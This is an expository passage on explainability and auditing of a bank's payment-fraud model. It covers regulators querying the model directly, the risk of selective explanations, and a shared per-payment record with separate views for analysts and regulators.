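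Bordt and colleagues conclude that a regulator should test the system directly. To check whether an explanation matches the model, the regulator must be able to submit cases and see the results, and with that access it no longer needs the explanation. For example, it could submit 10,000 pairs of payments that differ only in the shop's country and count how often the model blocks each version. Because the regulator chooses the cases, the bank can't influence the result through its reference set.

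This is a strong argument for giving regulators access to the model, but explanations can still help them. An explanation can suggest what to test, which is useful because regulators have limited staff and test data. Bordt and colleagues accept that researchers still have to establish how much a regulator can learn from querying a model. Tests of the current model also can't show why an earlier version blocked Ben. Ben still needs to know the reasons, and he can't submit 10,000 payments to find them.

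A supervisor deals with the same bank for years, which should discourage the bank from giving false explanations. This does much less to discourage accurate but selective ones, since each would pass a check. Requiring the bank to commit to a method, settings and reference set in advance would at least stop it from picking the most convenient combination for each complaint. With a model as simple as the one in the example, the regulator could also ignore SHAP and read the 0.40 and 0.30 directly.

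A bank and its analysts have mostly the same interests, since both gain when analysts catch the model's mistakes. The interests of a security vendor and its customers are less closely aligned. If renewals depend on how much analysts trust a detector, the vendor has a reason to prefer persuasive explanations to ones that expose the detector's errors.

### One record with separate views

Preece and colleagues suggest combining everything different stakeholders need in one "explanation object" with three layers. The first would trace an output to the model's internal workings, the second would justify the output in terms people understand, and the third would give assurance that the system follows broader policies. In their example of a system that identifies wildlife, the layers are a map of the pixels that led to the label "gorilla", a description of the gorilla's features, and examples showing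 that the system doesn't mistake people for gorillas.

A bank could keep a similar record for every payment and show each party a different part of it:

| Part of the record | Analyst's view | Regulator's view |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the model received them | Those relevant to the payment | All of them |
| Model version and threshold | Hidden | Shown |
| Explanation | Plain reasons, linked to evidence | The same reasons, with the method, settings and reference set |
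| Human review | The analyst's own notes | What the analyst saw, did and had time to do |
| Eventual outcome | Feedback on past decisions | Error rates across all payments |

The bank has to record approved payments too, because they include the missed frauds. Saving 87 eight-byte values for each of 4.2 million daily payments takes about 2.9 gigabytes a day, or roughly a terabyte a year, which is easy to store. The outcomes are harder to collect, because customers may take weeks to report a fraud and some never notice it.

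A shared record would make selective explanation easier to detect. If the bank told its analyst that the main reason was the foreign shop, but later told the regulator that the main reason was the amount, the record would contain the original explanation and its reference set. The record must also preserve what the analyst saw. If someone adds Ben's flight booking to it afterwards, the block will look more careless than it was.

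A complete record can still be hard to use correctly. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) distinguishes access to internal information from usable evidence, and tests whether audit reports written by language models rely on evidence from a different case. Every item in Ben's record therefore needs a label that identifies his payment and the model version that scored it.

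Separate views of one record could serve both analysts and regulators well for individual decisions, but they would cover only part of a regulator's work. The record could supply about three of the ten types of information that the Dutch supervisors wanted: the reasons for an outcome, the inputs and, once the outcomes are known, the accuracy. The rest, such as who is accountable and how the bank designed and tested the system, require separate documents and interviews.

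The record also comes from the bank, which could omit or change details. So the regulator also needs the saved model, to rerun Ben's payment and test cases of its own. If the model returns 0.80 again, the recorded score is probably genuine, but the regulator still has to judge whether the bank was right to block a payment with that score.
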